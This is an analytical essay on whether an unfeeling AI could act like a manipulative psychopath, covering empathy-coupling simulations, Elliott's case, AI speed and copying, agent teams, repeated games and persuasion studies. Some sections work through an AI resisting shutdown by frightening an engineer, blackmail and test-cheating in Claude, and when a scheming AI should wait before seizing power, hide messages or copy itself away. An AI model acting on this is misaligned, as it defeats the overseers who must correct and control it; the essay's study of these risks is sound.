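When both agents are hungry, the one with the food feeds itself first, because eating reduces its coupled drive by 2.94 and passing the food reduces it by only 1.47. Once fed, an agent that looks one step ahead shares only if the coupling weight on its partner's drive is above 0.1, because sharing carries a 10 percent risk that it will go hungry itself. With a weight of 0.05, it would let its partner starve, even though its partner's hunger still adds slightly to its own drive.

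The trained agents behaved largely as expected from these sums. The possessor rarely passed food when it had no empathy, and cognitive empathy didn't make it pass food more often, so these runs stayed short. The two agents survived for long periods in both coupled conditions. The possessor that couldn't see its partner's energy passed food often, apparently more than the partner needed. The one that could see it was more likely to pass food when the partner was hungry.

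Yoshida and Man also tested agents in two larger worlds, and again neither vulnerability nor knowledge of a partner's need produced sharing without coupling. In one world, the possessor had to fetch food from one end of a row of five positions and carry it to a partner trapped at the other end. In the other, both agents moved around a field, and occasional accidents left one of them unable to move until the other fed it.

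The simulations are small. The first has two actions, no surroundings and a network with two layers of 16 units, and even in the field the layers have only 64 units. No agent could lie, threaten or persuade, so the results are not direct evidence about manipulation. The agents also did not fear death in any ordinary sense. A fed possessor earned zero reward at every step however long it lived, and the reward formula did not penalise the end of a run, so the experiment tests hunger more than mortality.

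The result also follows fairly directly from the set-up, since an agent rewarded for its partner's wellbeing will tend to help its partner. An earlier version of the work, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024), calls the coupling a "hypothetical" term added to the reward. It concludes that helping requires some motivation beyond each agent's own homeostasis. Yoshida and Man added that motivation themselves, as Byrnes would have programmers add sympathy.

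Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, repeated the comparison with a hand-written agent that doesn't learn, so that he could examine its mechanism. The agent judges each plan only by its own predicted internal state, and its partner's distress can affect that state through only one channel. Helping stopped when he cut the channel, and also when he fed it a false reading of the partner's energy. In his food-sharing task, sharing lowered the final energy of the agent that had the food from 0.79 to 0.54 and raised its partner's from 0.19 to 0.44.

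Sanyal's agent began to share only when the weight on its partner's distress reached about 0.91, far more than the 0.1 in the example above. In a second task, where it had to carry food along a corridor, a weight of 0.25 was enough when staying alive took little energy. When he made the agent use more energy and made food less nourishing, it stopped helping at every weight he tried, up to 1. So no particular amount of coupling guarantees help, and a machine tuned in easy conditions might abandon people in hard ones. Sanyal warns against calling any of this empathy. He also points out that without coupling his agent had no way to act on what it saw, so he hasn't shown that observation could never lead to helping in a richer system.

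The possessor that sees its partner's hunger and eats anyway fits the standard account of psychopaths, who supposedly know what others feel without sharing it. Larsen's review of empathy tests casts doubt on that account, and a simulation can't settle whether it is true of people. The simulation does show that the account is coherent, because a selfish agent given perfect knowledge of another's need stays selfish. The possessor never takes anything from its partner or gains from its partner's hunger, so it is indifferent rather than cruel, like the hospital's AI agent that lies for good ratings.

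### Whether care could arise by itself

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, hope that designers might not need to add care by hand. They borrow two ideas from the philosopher Martin Heidegger. An embodied agent is part of the world it acts on, so the world can damage its senses, its limbs and even its ability to decide. It is also mortal, meaning that without constant effort it drifts towards states it can't recover from.

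An agent that needs to stay alive benefits from keeping its options open, since the more it can do, the more ways it has to survive. Christov-Moore and colleagues call an agent's influence over what happens next "empowerment," which other agents can increase or reduce. They argue that, over a long period, agents that pool resources and information can usually do more than agents that fight, so each has a reason to keep the others capable. An agent might also start to treat a reliable companion as part of itself, since its control over its own body is imperfect and the companion may be nearly as predictable as a limb.

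They also expect a mortal agent to be cautious. An agent that had learned how harmful irreversible changes can be would avoid the drastic gambles that people fear from a powerful AI.

However, an act that is irreversible for one party can be harmless to another. If the debt collector drives the widow to suicide, the collector loses one of its forty thousand accounts. If an agent cares about people only because it needs them, its care lasts only as long as the need, and a machine that could replace human help would need people less and less. Christov-Moore and colleagues claim only that supporting others benefits an agent "in many cases", and they accept that agents may gain in the short term by restricting others.

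Their evidence doesn't really show care arising by itself. They cite simulated agents that try to keep as many futures open as possible, one of which gave up some of its own freedom so that a pet could move about more. It did so when the researchers included the pet's states in the agent's own representation. They also cite Yoshida and Man, whose uncoupled agents did not learn to care for each other even in the field, where either might need rescuing. This result isn't decisive, because each agent had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps, and the training gave little weight to anything more than a few hundred steps away. More far-sighted agents might have found a selfish reason to help.

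### Silencing the distress

An agent coupled to someone's distress needs a way to measure it. In most of Yoshida and Man's simulations, the program supplied the partner's true energy level. In a further experiment, the partner displayed its condition as five numbers, a sort of facial expression, which the possessor had to interpret. The possessor learned how its own expressions related to its own energy, then read its partner's expressions in the same way. In the five-position world, coupled agents that had learned to read expressions survived for 2,100 to 2,800 steps on average, compared with roughly 350 for agents that read them without coupling.

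The method assumes that both agents have the same kind of body. Overheating would not teach a machine how a frightened widow sounds, so it would have to learn to read people in some other way. A more serious problem is that the coupled agent gets its reward when the estimated distress falls, even if the distress itself does not. In Yoshida and Man's experiments, the possessor could lower the estimate only by handing over food, so even a bad estimate led it to help, though much less effectively. When they left the interpreting network untrained, with random settings, average survival in the five-position world fell to between about 1,100 and 1,600 steps. That was still far longer than without coupling, which surprised them.

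Suppose the debt collector's designers couple it to the distress in debtors' voices. It could lower the distress reading in many ways besides giving the widow more time to pay. For example, it could convince her that crying makes her debt larger, or contact her only by text. People do something similar when they feel better after crossing the road to avoid a beggar. The coupling itself gives the system a motive to manipulate, and a skilled manipulator could make a desperate person sound very calm. Even if designers could measure the distress itself, they would still face Byrnes's problem of the machine that cures unhappiness with heroin.

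### An agent that doesn't want to be switched off

Fear of punishment restrains some people, and owners could likewise threaten a machine that valued its own condition. But that machine would also have a reason to stop them from switching it off. In Bostrom's argument, a machine has a reason to survive only because surviving helps it achieve some other goal, so a debt-collecting machine that has recovered all the money loses nothing by shutting down. If its designers had also made survival a goal, it would still have a reason to keep running after the last debt was paid.

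Some invented numbers illustrate the conflict in Yoshida and Man's formula. A third state, Off, with a desirability of 0.001, would have a drive of 6.9. Suppose an engineer is about to switch the machine off, and it can stop her by frightening her, which would raise her own drive from 0.05 to 3.00. At a coupling weight of 0.5, the machine counts her fear as 1.5 and its own shutdown as 6.9, so it frightens her. It would accept shutdown only if the weight were above about 2.3, which means counting her drive more than twice as heavily as its own. Designers could make Off less undesirable, but the machine would then have less to lose from being switched off.

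Christov-Moore and colleagues admit that an agent motivated to persist "might resist shutdown or correction". They reply that a machine with the power to reshape the world and no stake in it may be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable machine might accept correction more readily because it shared people's priorities. The first argument is reasonable if designers must choose between those two machines, but they could also limit a machine's power without giving it a will to live. The second assumes that shared vulnerability leads to shared priorities. This is far from certain, since soldiers in rival armies are all vulnerable but have conflicting aims.

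A machine without feelings could also be dangerous. Stewart denies that a machine could ever understand death, but thinks one might still take "desperate measures" to avoid deactivation and plead convincingly for mercy.

The closest evidence from real systems comes from emotion patterns in Claude, and it is mixed. In the blackmail scenario, weakening "nervous" and strengthening "desperate" both led to more blackmail. When Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model programming tasks that it couldn't complete honestly, the "desperate" pattern grew stronger as its attempts failed. Strengthening the pattern artificially led to more cheating, sometimes in calm, methodical prose with no hint of desperation. These patterns come from human writing and not from a vulnerable body, so they are an imperfect guide to what Man and Damasio propose. But they suggest that adding "fear" to a machine is too vague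 a plan, since one kind might restrain it and another might push it into blackmail.

### Damasio's patient Elliott

The psychopath scenario assumes that a machine without emotion could still plan well. The case of Elliott is a reason to doubt this. He became emotionally numb after a brain tumour and surgery damaged the lower and middle parts of the front of his brain. His basic intelligence seemed intact, but he could no longer make decisions well. Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc (2023), in *Economic and social values in the brain*, quote the original account of his attempts to choose a restaurant. He would spend hours comparing menus and seating plans, drive to each place to see how busy it was, and still be unable to decide. He also ignored warnings from family and friends, put all his savings into a business with a former colleague whom their employer had fired, and went bankrupt.

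Damasio explains this with the somatic marker hypothesis, which holds that when people consider an option, bodily feelings from past experience mark it as promising or dangerous before they have reasoned it through. Without these feelings, a person has to compare every detail and has no sense of when to stop. By the same reasoning, an AI without emotions might be very bad at scheming because it would be unable to choose among thousands of possible lies. Elliott hardly seems a master manipulator, since he apparently trusted a man he shouldn't have.

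Much of the experimental support comes from the Iowa gambling task, in which people draw cards from four decks. Two decks pay large sums but lose players even more, and the other two pay small sums but leave players ahead. According to *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making*, critics object that players may simply work out which decks are better, and that it is unclear whether the emotion comes before or after the choice. Defenders answer that these objections don't refute the hypothesis and that other kinds of evidence support it.

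Studies of groups of patients with damage to the same region suggest that Elliott is unusual. Messimeris and colleagues report that such patients are sometimes less consistent in their choices, but that the effects are small and the patients "can still make decisions readily". Their clearest difficulty is changing course when a choice that used to be rewarded no longer is. Some of them also reacted normally to winning money, so the damage doesn't simply abolish emotion. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* points out, about a similar case, that such an injury may harm thinking directly as well as feeling. Elliott's case is therefore weak evidence that emotion is essential to planning, even in humans.

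Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, related the case to machines in a conversation with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025). He recalled a patient, perhaps Elliott, who lost his emotions and needed hours to choose his socks. Sutskever suggested that emotions work similarly to a value function, the part of some AI systems that estimates partway through a task how well it is going. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows that something has gone wrong before the game ends. Sutskever wasn't sure that a model could learn from text alone everything emotions do for people. But he thought a system without a value function could still do anything that a system with one can, only more slowly.

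Deep Blue scored chess positions without feeling anything about them. An AI debt collector could similarly have a value function that estimated, after every sentence, how much money the conversation was likely to bring in. That would help it avoid Elliott's indecision without making it care about the widow, because the function would estimate only the money.

Concern for others and good decision-making may be harder to separate in people than in machines. Messimeris and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that the same brain cells assign value both to ordinary goods and to social considerations such as fairness. If it is correct, damage that makes someone indifferent to other people would often impair their other decisions too, which might be one reason why callous people who also plan brilliantly are hard to find. An engineer writing a machine's value function isn't bound by that arrangement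 and can leave other people out altogether.

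## What speed, copying and an unlimited lifespan add

A machine that plans well and pursues only money might be no more dangerous than one callous, competent person. The scale premise is that it would be far more dangerous, because it works faster than people, runs in as many copies as its owner can pay for, and doesn't die. These advantages affect manipulation differently, although people tend to list them together as if each made it worse in the same way. In particular, a long life on its own gives the machine a reason to behave well.

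### Speed and the widow's attention

Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, writes about 62 tokens per second, according to Artificial Analysis' benchmark page *Claude Fable 5.1*. A token is a word or piece of a word, averaging roughly three quarters of a word in English. OpenAI offers another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at up to 750 tokens per second, according to its *Previewing Ultrafast mode*. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) combined 190 studies of human reading speed.

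| Activity | Words per minute | Compared with silent reading |
|---|---|---|
| Narrating an audiobook | 140 to 180 | 0.6 to 0.8 times |
| Reading English non-fiction silently | 238 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 writing | about 2,800 | 12 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol writing in Ultrafast mode | up to about 34,000 | 140 times |

Suppose the debt collector sends the widow a message of 300 words. At Fable's speed, it writes the message in about 6 seconds, and she takes 76 seconds to read it. Ultrafast mode would cut the writing to half a second and the whole exchange from 82 seconds to 76. Speed would help even less on the telephone. A review that Brysbaert cites found that listeners understand a little less as speech gets faster and that the loss becomes steeper above about 275 words per minute, so the widow could not understand a collector that talked at 2,800.

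Careful thought can also make a model slower than a person. GPT-6 Astra, set to maximum effort, takes 214 seconds to begin its answer, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. That delay is too long for a phone call like the one with the widow.

But a fast model can use the time while she reads. In 76 seconds, Ultrafast mode could produce more than 42,000 words of notes and drafts. It could write twenty possible replies, predict her reaction to each and send the best one. No human collector can do this, and it probably helps. But the model has to base all of this on what she has revealed so far. If she has written only "I'll pay when I can", the model can't discover that her sister is a lawyer, however much it analyzes the message.

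Speed matters more where nobody has to read anything, as when the system moves money. It also matters a lot for supervision. If each of the forty thousand debtors exchanges 500 words a day with the system, the lender would need 175 people reading at normal speed for eight hours a day to cover all 20 million words. A real lender would check a sample. If the system used a cruel tactic on one debtor in a thousand, a supervisor who read 400 conversations a day would have about a one in three chance of seeing it on any given day.

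### A million conversations

The system writes faster than the widow can read, so it can write to other people while she reads. One stream of text at Fable's speed can keep about twelve people reading without a pause. Copies of the system can reach as many more people as the owner's budget allows.

If an AI had one conversation with each of a million voters and raised opposition to a new hospital from 50 to 53 percent, it would have changed 30,000 minds. That is enough to decide a close vote, even though 97 in 100 conversations achieved nothing. The 3-point shift is an invented figure, since measured effects vary a good deal with the topic and the method. A canvasser with the same success rate who had twenty conversations a day would need 137 years to match the AI, working every day.

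An organised group of people can already do this, since five thousand canvassers could finish in ten days. But they would want wages, some would refuse to lie about the hospital, and one might talk to a journalist. Copies of a model that is willing to lie have none of these drawbacks.

Several things would reduce the 30,000:

- Rival messages. If the hospital's supporters run an equally persuasive system and reach 60 percent of the same voters, they win back 18,000, which leaves 12,000.
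- Fading. If half of what remains wears off each month and the vote is two months away, 12,000 becomes 3,000. The campaign could repeat its messages just before the vote, though a second conversation about a hospital probably persuades fewer people than the first.
- Copies that fail alike. The same model tends to produce the same arguments and the same mistakes. When one voter catches it inventing a statistic, her neighbours may find that statistic on their own phones.
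- Defenders with AI of their own. A voter's assistant could check the claims as they arrive.

Copies of a model have similar habits, so a bank that learns to recognise one can more easily recognise the others. Catching a human fraudster is less help in catching the next, because each has their own habits. The attacker can tell the copies to vary their style, but this disguises their wording better than their method. The similarity also helps the attacker, because the copies can share whatever works.

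Defenders have an easier job in some ways. An assistant working for the widow only needs to know that the lender can't take her house and tell her so, without having to out-argue the debt collector. But the attacker chooses whom to approach, and its best targets are people without an assistant. An assistant built on the same model as the collector might also be fooled by arguments that work on that model.

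### When cheats are no longer rare

If Linda Mealey is right, cheating benefits people only while cheats are rare, and copying removes this limit for an AI. In a hypothetical example illustrating her theory, a human cheat does better to become honest once fewer than 60 percent of partners are trusting, because his time is limited and each attempt to cheat takes the place of an honest deal.

A fraudster who runs copies of an AI spends only some computing time on each attempt. If he loses 0.1 points per attempt and earns 5 per success, cheating is profitable as long as more than 2 percent of people are trusting. Junk email already keeps coming for the same reason, even though almost everybody ignores it, because sending it costs almost nothing.

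The Next Web raised a similar worry in 2019, that a society used to psychopaths making up less than one percent of its population might soon have an artificial one in every pocket. It described an experiment in which researchers divided 190 students into groups with different proportions of people high in psychopathic traits, then had them play a game that rewarded cooperation. Groups with many such people cooperated significantly less than groups with none, but that could be because those people cooperated less themselves. The experiment would support the worry about society only if the other students also became less cooperative, and even then, groups of students can't show how a whole country would adjust.

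If people did adjust by trusting nobody, it would mostly hurt honest callers. A nurse who called the widow about a test result would have trouble proving that she was a nurse.

Reputation could restore some of the old limit. Copies sold under one well-known name share a reputation, so a scandal in one town hurts sales everywhere. Unlike a human cheat, a famous company can't escape its record by moving. But reputation doesn't restrain copies that work anonymously or take a new name for every call, so it matters whether people can find out whom a machine is working for.

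### Well-behaved agents in teams

Copies of a model can also work together, and an agent that behaves well alone may behave worse in a team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on the same jobs, using five Anthropic models. In one job, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

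No program could meet both the safety target and the cost target. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and meeting the safety target meant treating at least 27 of them, which brings the average cost to $1,445 even with no unnecessary treatment. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up to lower the cost.

Each team had a project manager, which divided the work into eight parts, and eight coders, which couldn't message one another. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 or less for the two weaker models. But the gap didn't always grow with ability. When the agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the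 smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, which also makes bystanders in a crowd slow to help. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams tested less and noticed harm less often than single agents, and when they did notice it, they were more likely to explain it away or leave it to someone else. Controlling for these three behaviours reduced the single agent's average advantage from 24 percentage points to 4. The same behaviours explained the gap less well for the recommender.

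Peer review among the agents did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements and to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with the power to change anyone's part of it. Its success is further evidence that the teams had gone wrong because no agent had this responsibility.

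The study covers only Claude models, on tasks that force a choice between safety and money. But a team can evidently do harm without a psychopath in it. Suppose one agent selects debtors, another writes to them and a third collects the payments. Each could do its job decently while the widow sank into despair, because no agent was assigned to notice. A conspiracy among copies might have the same weakness, since a plot also needs somebody to check that the parts fit together, and the agents in the study's teams did not share their reasoning or chat history.

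### A long life in a repeated game

Game theorists use the prisoner's dilemma to study when selfish players cooperate. Two players each choose to cooperate or cheat, without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the victim gets 0. In a single round, a player scores more by cheating, whatever the other player does.

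Now suppose they play round after round, and each cooperates until the other cheats, then cheats for ever. Let w be the weight that a player gives to the next round compared with the present one. At w = 0.9, a point in the next round is worth 0.9 of a point now, and a point in the round after that is worth 0.81. The weight is low if the player is impatient or may not live to see the next round. The two options are worth:

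cooperating throughout: 3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3 / (1 − w)

cheating now: 5 + w + w² + … = 5 + w / (1 − w)

Cooperating is at least as good when 3 / (1 − w) ≥ 5 + w / (1 − w). Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4w, and therefore

w ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

In this game, a long life alone favours cooperation. A man with a month to live has little reason to worry about his reputation, but a machine that expects to run for centuries, and cares about what happens in them, gives the future a weight close to 1, far above the threshold.

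The derivation assumes that the victim always notices cheating, but a good manipulator's victims often don't. Suppose the other player detects each act of cheating with probability q and keeps cooperating until then. Constant cheating is then worthwhile only if q is below (1 − w) / w. At a weight of 0.9, the cheat can accept a detection risk of up to one in nine per round. At 0.99 he can accept only one in 99, because he would lose so many good years if exposed. So even weak detection should deter a player with a long future, provided that somebody can punish what they detect. The widow can't punish the collector, because she owes the money whether or not she catches the lie. Any punishment has to come from the lender, a court or a regulator.

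A more serious problem is that the threshold depends on what the cheat gets after cooperation breaks down. Raise the machine's payoff from 1 to 2.9 and leave everything else alone:

w ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 2.9) ≈ 0.95

At a weight of 0.9, cooperating throughout is still worth 30 points, but cheating is now worth 31.1 instead of 14. If the payoff after a breakdown reaches 3, the threshold reaches 1, and cooperation has no advantage at any lower weight. The machine then gets 3 points in every later round whatever it does, and it can get 5 now by cheating.

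A payoff of 2.9 would apply to a machine that could manage almost as well without people, with its own electricity, its own money and some way of repairing its chips. Today's systems depend on people for all of this, and people can also switch them off. If a system that is switched off gets a payoff of 0 in every later round, the threshold falls to 0.4. Dependence on others therefore matters more than lifespan. This is also true of people. For example, a king with a loyal army can treat his subjects badly even if he expects a long reign.

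Patience can also help an exploiter who keeps cooperation from breaking down completely. The Next Web describes research from the Max Planck Society in which the best strategy for players competing for a bonus was to be a "friendly extortioner", who seems cooperative but gets the other player to cooperate more than the extortioner does. A debt collector, for example, might keep every promise about payment dates and lie only about the fees.

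### Now or in ten years

A machine that depends on people today may not depend on them later, so it would have a reason to cooperate now and cheat once it no longer needs them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the usual term for this, the "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it has enough power to pursue its real goals despite human resistance.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks a hostile AI could wait a very long time before turning on people, because it would be functionally immortal. *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* describes how it would make itself useful in power grids, finance, health care and supply chains, and gain people's trust. After some decades, people would depend on it so heavily that they could hardly resist. In terms of the repeated game, waiting also makes the machine less dependent on people.

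Whether an AI should wait before trying to seize power depends on how much its chances would improve and how likely its developers are to replace it first. Suppose it has a 10 percent chance of succeeding now and would have a 60 percent chance in ten years. If the risk of replacement is 5 percent a year, it survives the ten years with a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. Its chance of success by waiting is then 0.6 × 0.6, or about 36 percent, so it should wait. If the risk is 20 percent a year, its chance of surviving is only 11 percent. Waiting then gives it about a 6 percent chance of success, so it does better to act now. The two choices are about equal when the yearly risk is 16 percent.

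The AI could also act at some point between now and ten years from now. If its chance of success starts at 10 percent and rises by five points each year, and its yearly risk of replacement is 20 percent, its best plan is to wait two or three years. That gives it a nearly 13 percent chance overall, which is better than acting now or waiting for decades.

*Can the AI afford to wait?*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, makes this case without the numbers. Developers might abandon a model because a rival's is better or because the board has fired the chief executive. Or they might keep the model but change its goal through further training, which is just as bad from the AI's point of view. The post argues that a scheming AI can't count on its goal surviving training. Some people expect the goal to survive because the AI performs well whatever its goal is, which leaves training nothing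 to correct, but this also means that nothing in training keeps the goal in place. If waiting is that risky, the first takeover attempt might come from a fairly weak AI, and people might defeat it.

One commenter on the post pointed out that an AI that is unlikely to win has other options, such as offering people something in exchange for what it wants, or arguing openly for its goals in writings that would outlast it. Another doubted that the first AI capable of a takeover would be so rational about timing. Some systems would probably act too early and others would wait too long, and a single early attempt would be enough to warn people about the systems still waiting.

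Patience also requires a goal that reaches far enough into the future. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives the example of a model that wants gold coins over the next six months and can't escape for at least a year. Even if it could live forever, it would have no reason to plan an escape. An unlimited lifespan lets a system wait, but its interest in the distant future has to come from somewhere else. A debt collector whose performance the lender reviews every quarter may have no such interest.

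### How long a model lasts

On 29 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6.1 Sol had replaced GPT-6 Sol after seven days. That is an extreme case, but other models are also replaced quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September and by November was selling its successor at a lower price (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2*). Even if a model had a 50 percent chance of lasting each year, waiting ten years would give it a 0.06 percent chance of success in the example above. The plan that Yampolskiy describes would therefore almost certainly fail for any particular model today.

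A developer can keep a model's weights after replacing the model. A stored model cannot plan or act, and whoever holds the weights decides whether to run it again. A goal might last for decades, though, if it passes from each model to the next.

In a 2023 example, written when GPT-6 was still hypothetical, Carlsmith supposes that GPT-6 has a strange goal and can't escape, but that GPT-8 will be able to. Behaving well in training might protect GPT-6's goal for the rest of that training, but it wouldn't give GPT-8 the same goal. To pass the goal on, GPT-6 would have to influence how people train GPT-7 without getting caught, and GPT-7 would have to do the same for GPT-8. Alternatively, similar training might produce the same strange goal in every generation without any plotting.

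By the same calculation about waiting, with a new model every six months, each would have to pass on the goal with a probability of at least 91 percent for a ten-year wait to match acting now. That seems difficult for models that must work in secret, particularly since their developers failed to give them the intended goals while working in the open. The goal would persist much more easily if it came from something constant, such as the human text on which developers train every model, or customers who keep paying for whatever recovers the most money.

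A model could try to avoid retraining by copying itself to a computer that its developers don't control. It would keep its goal, but it would stop improving while its opponents got newer models every few months. Its chances would rise only if people came to depend on it, and few people would give an outdated model in hiding control of the power grid. So the argument for waiting decades works only for an AI that keeps improving without its goals changing. A future system that could redesign itself might manage this, and Yampolskiy is writing about a superintelligence, but the limitation is a reason not to apply his scenario to present models.

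Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* treats the short career of such models as an opportunity. It argues that an AI with less than a 1 percent chance of gaining lasting power should expect more capable successors with different goals to make it obsolete, so it might do better to make a deal with people. The AI would admit that it is misaligned, end any sabotage and report the security holes it knows about. In return, it would get money held by a foundation that represents its interests. This is a repeated game again, because the AI still needs others. Such a deal is difficult because the AI has to trust people to pay after it has confessed. Redwood Research adds that people could learn a lot from the negotiations, whereas the AI would by default forget them.

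Forgetting is the other practical limit on an endless life. A language model normally starts each conversation knowing only what is in its weights and whatever text the software gives it. GPT-6 Astra can take in a million tokens at once, about 1,500 pages according to Artificial Analysis. At 500 words a day, that is enough for four years of correspondence with the widow, so forgetting wouldn't stop the debt collector from manipulating her for years. But the same million tokens would hold less than an hour of its correspondence with all forty thousand debtors, so no single copy could follow the whole operation, and the copies would have to rely on summaries and shared files.

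Those files belong to the lender, who can read, edit or delete them. A human schemer can keep a plan in his head for thirty years, but a language model's plan would have to survive in its weights, which developers keep changing, or in notes that other people can open. Copies might learn to hide messages to each other in ordinary-looking text, and a lender who was pleased with the money might never check the files.

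## How well AI systems manipulate people, and what trains them to

Running forty thousand copies of an AI debt collector makes sense only if one copy can change what somebody believes or does. Researchers have tested this on tens of thousands of people, mostly by having chatbots argue with them about politics. These experiments are good evidence about persuasion, but the psychopath scenario is about manipulation, which is much harder to measure.

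### Measuring persuasion and manipulation

Researchers typically measure persuasion by asking people to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation with an AI. A control group has a neutral conversation or none. If the first group ends up 10 points closer to the AI's side than the control group, the effect is 10 points. This measure doesn't distinguish between good evidence, an invented statistic and an appeal to guilt.

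Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to separate these possibilities in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). They treat manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion. They separately recorded how often people changed their minds and how often the AI used any of eight manipulative tactics. These included appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency and making people doubt their own perception. Another language model counted the tactics in the transcripts. The counts are rough, because that model was right about 95 percent of the time on clear cases but only 57 percent on a set of difficult ones.

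Another approach is to have the AI argue for something false. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers on a quiz. On about half of the questions, chosen at random, a persuader argued for the wrong answer. If people did worse with a persuader than they would have alone, the persuader had misled them, whatever tactics it used.

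### AI against human persuaders

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate online for about ten minutes, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant's opponent was either GPT-4 or another person, and some opponents could see the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that a participant would agree more with the opponent afterwards were 81 percent higher than when the opponent was a person without it. When GPT-4 didn't have the information, the odds were 22 percent higher, a difference that could have been due to chance.

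The team originally concluded that the personal information had made GPT-4 more persuasive. In an *Author Correction* (2026), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported a calculation error and said the difference between GPT-4 with and without the information was not statistically significant (P = 0.07). GPT-4 with the information was still more persuasive than people, but the experiment can't show that the information was the reason.

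Liu and colleagues gave the human persuaders a better chance by paying them for each success. People who took the quiz alone got 70 percent of the answers right. When a human argued for the wrong answers, they got 62 percent right, and when Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, they got 55 percent. Claude was also better than the human persuaders at steering people to the right answers, but by a smaller margin. A second model, DeepSeek v3, did about as well as the human persuaders overall but was better than they were at misleading people.

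Claude began the quiz about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by roughly a point with each question, mainly when it was arguing for wrong answers. After people had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they went along with Claude 60 percent of the time, down from 73 percent. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. A debt collector that lied to the widow for months might also become less persuasive, if she could notice the lies.

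Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined the studies available at the time and found practically no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and people (0.02 standard deviations). But there were few studies, and their results varied widely with the model, the type of conversation and the subject. We also can't learn much about the best models from an average over older and newer ones.

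Newer models have beaten much stronger opponents. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinions, compared with a neutral chat.

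| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to the debaters' speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI without those limits | about 12.9 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. Even so, the best individual score among the debaters and members of the public was 9.9.

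The team also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. After the conversation, people could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had a neutral chat, those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more, and those who talked to Claude gave about 21p more. The skill premise therefore looks sound, at least for persuasion in written conversations between strangers.

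### Facts against personal weaknesses

The debt collector works out who is ashamed, lonely or frightened and uses those feelings, but the AI that beat the debaters seems to have won mainly by supplying more facts. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to short messages at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. People then rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less and felt less understood, though the rating for feeling understood fell only about half as much.

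The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, because the coached debaters made fewer than five claims per conversation and still tied with an AI that made 12.

This experiment also shows why writing speed matters even though the widow's reading speed is limited. A human debater took 95 seconds to write 54 words. At that rate, a human would need more than eight minutes to write 294 words, the average length of the AI's replies. The AI's advantage might be much smaller by telephone, because people talk far faster than they type, but the experiment tested only text.

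Length limits may help explain the weaker results in earlier studies. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so it wrote less than its human opponents. Liu and colleagues had found that Claude used more words such as "completely" and "totally", and suggested that it won by sounding certain. But in the contest with the debaters, the AI won while using fewer such words than the humans.

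Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, compared facts with psychological methods of persuasion. In experiments with 76,977 people in the UK, they told 19 models to use one of eight strategies. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Models told to fit the argument to the listener's moral values, or to use deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's own experiences, did worse than those given only the plain instruction.

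Personal information helped very little, adding 0.43 points on average. The researchers gave some models the participant's opinion and reasons, and trained others on details such as age and party as well.

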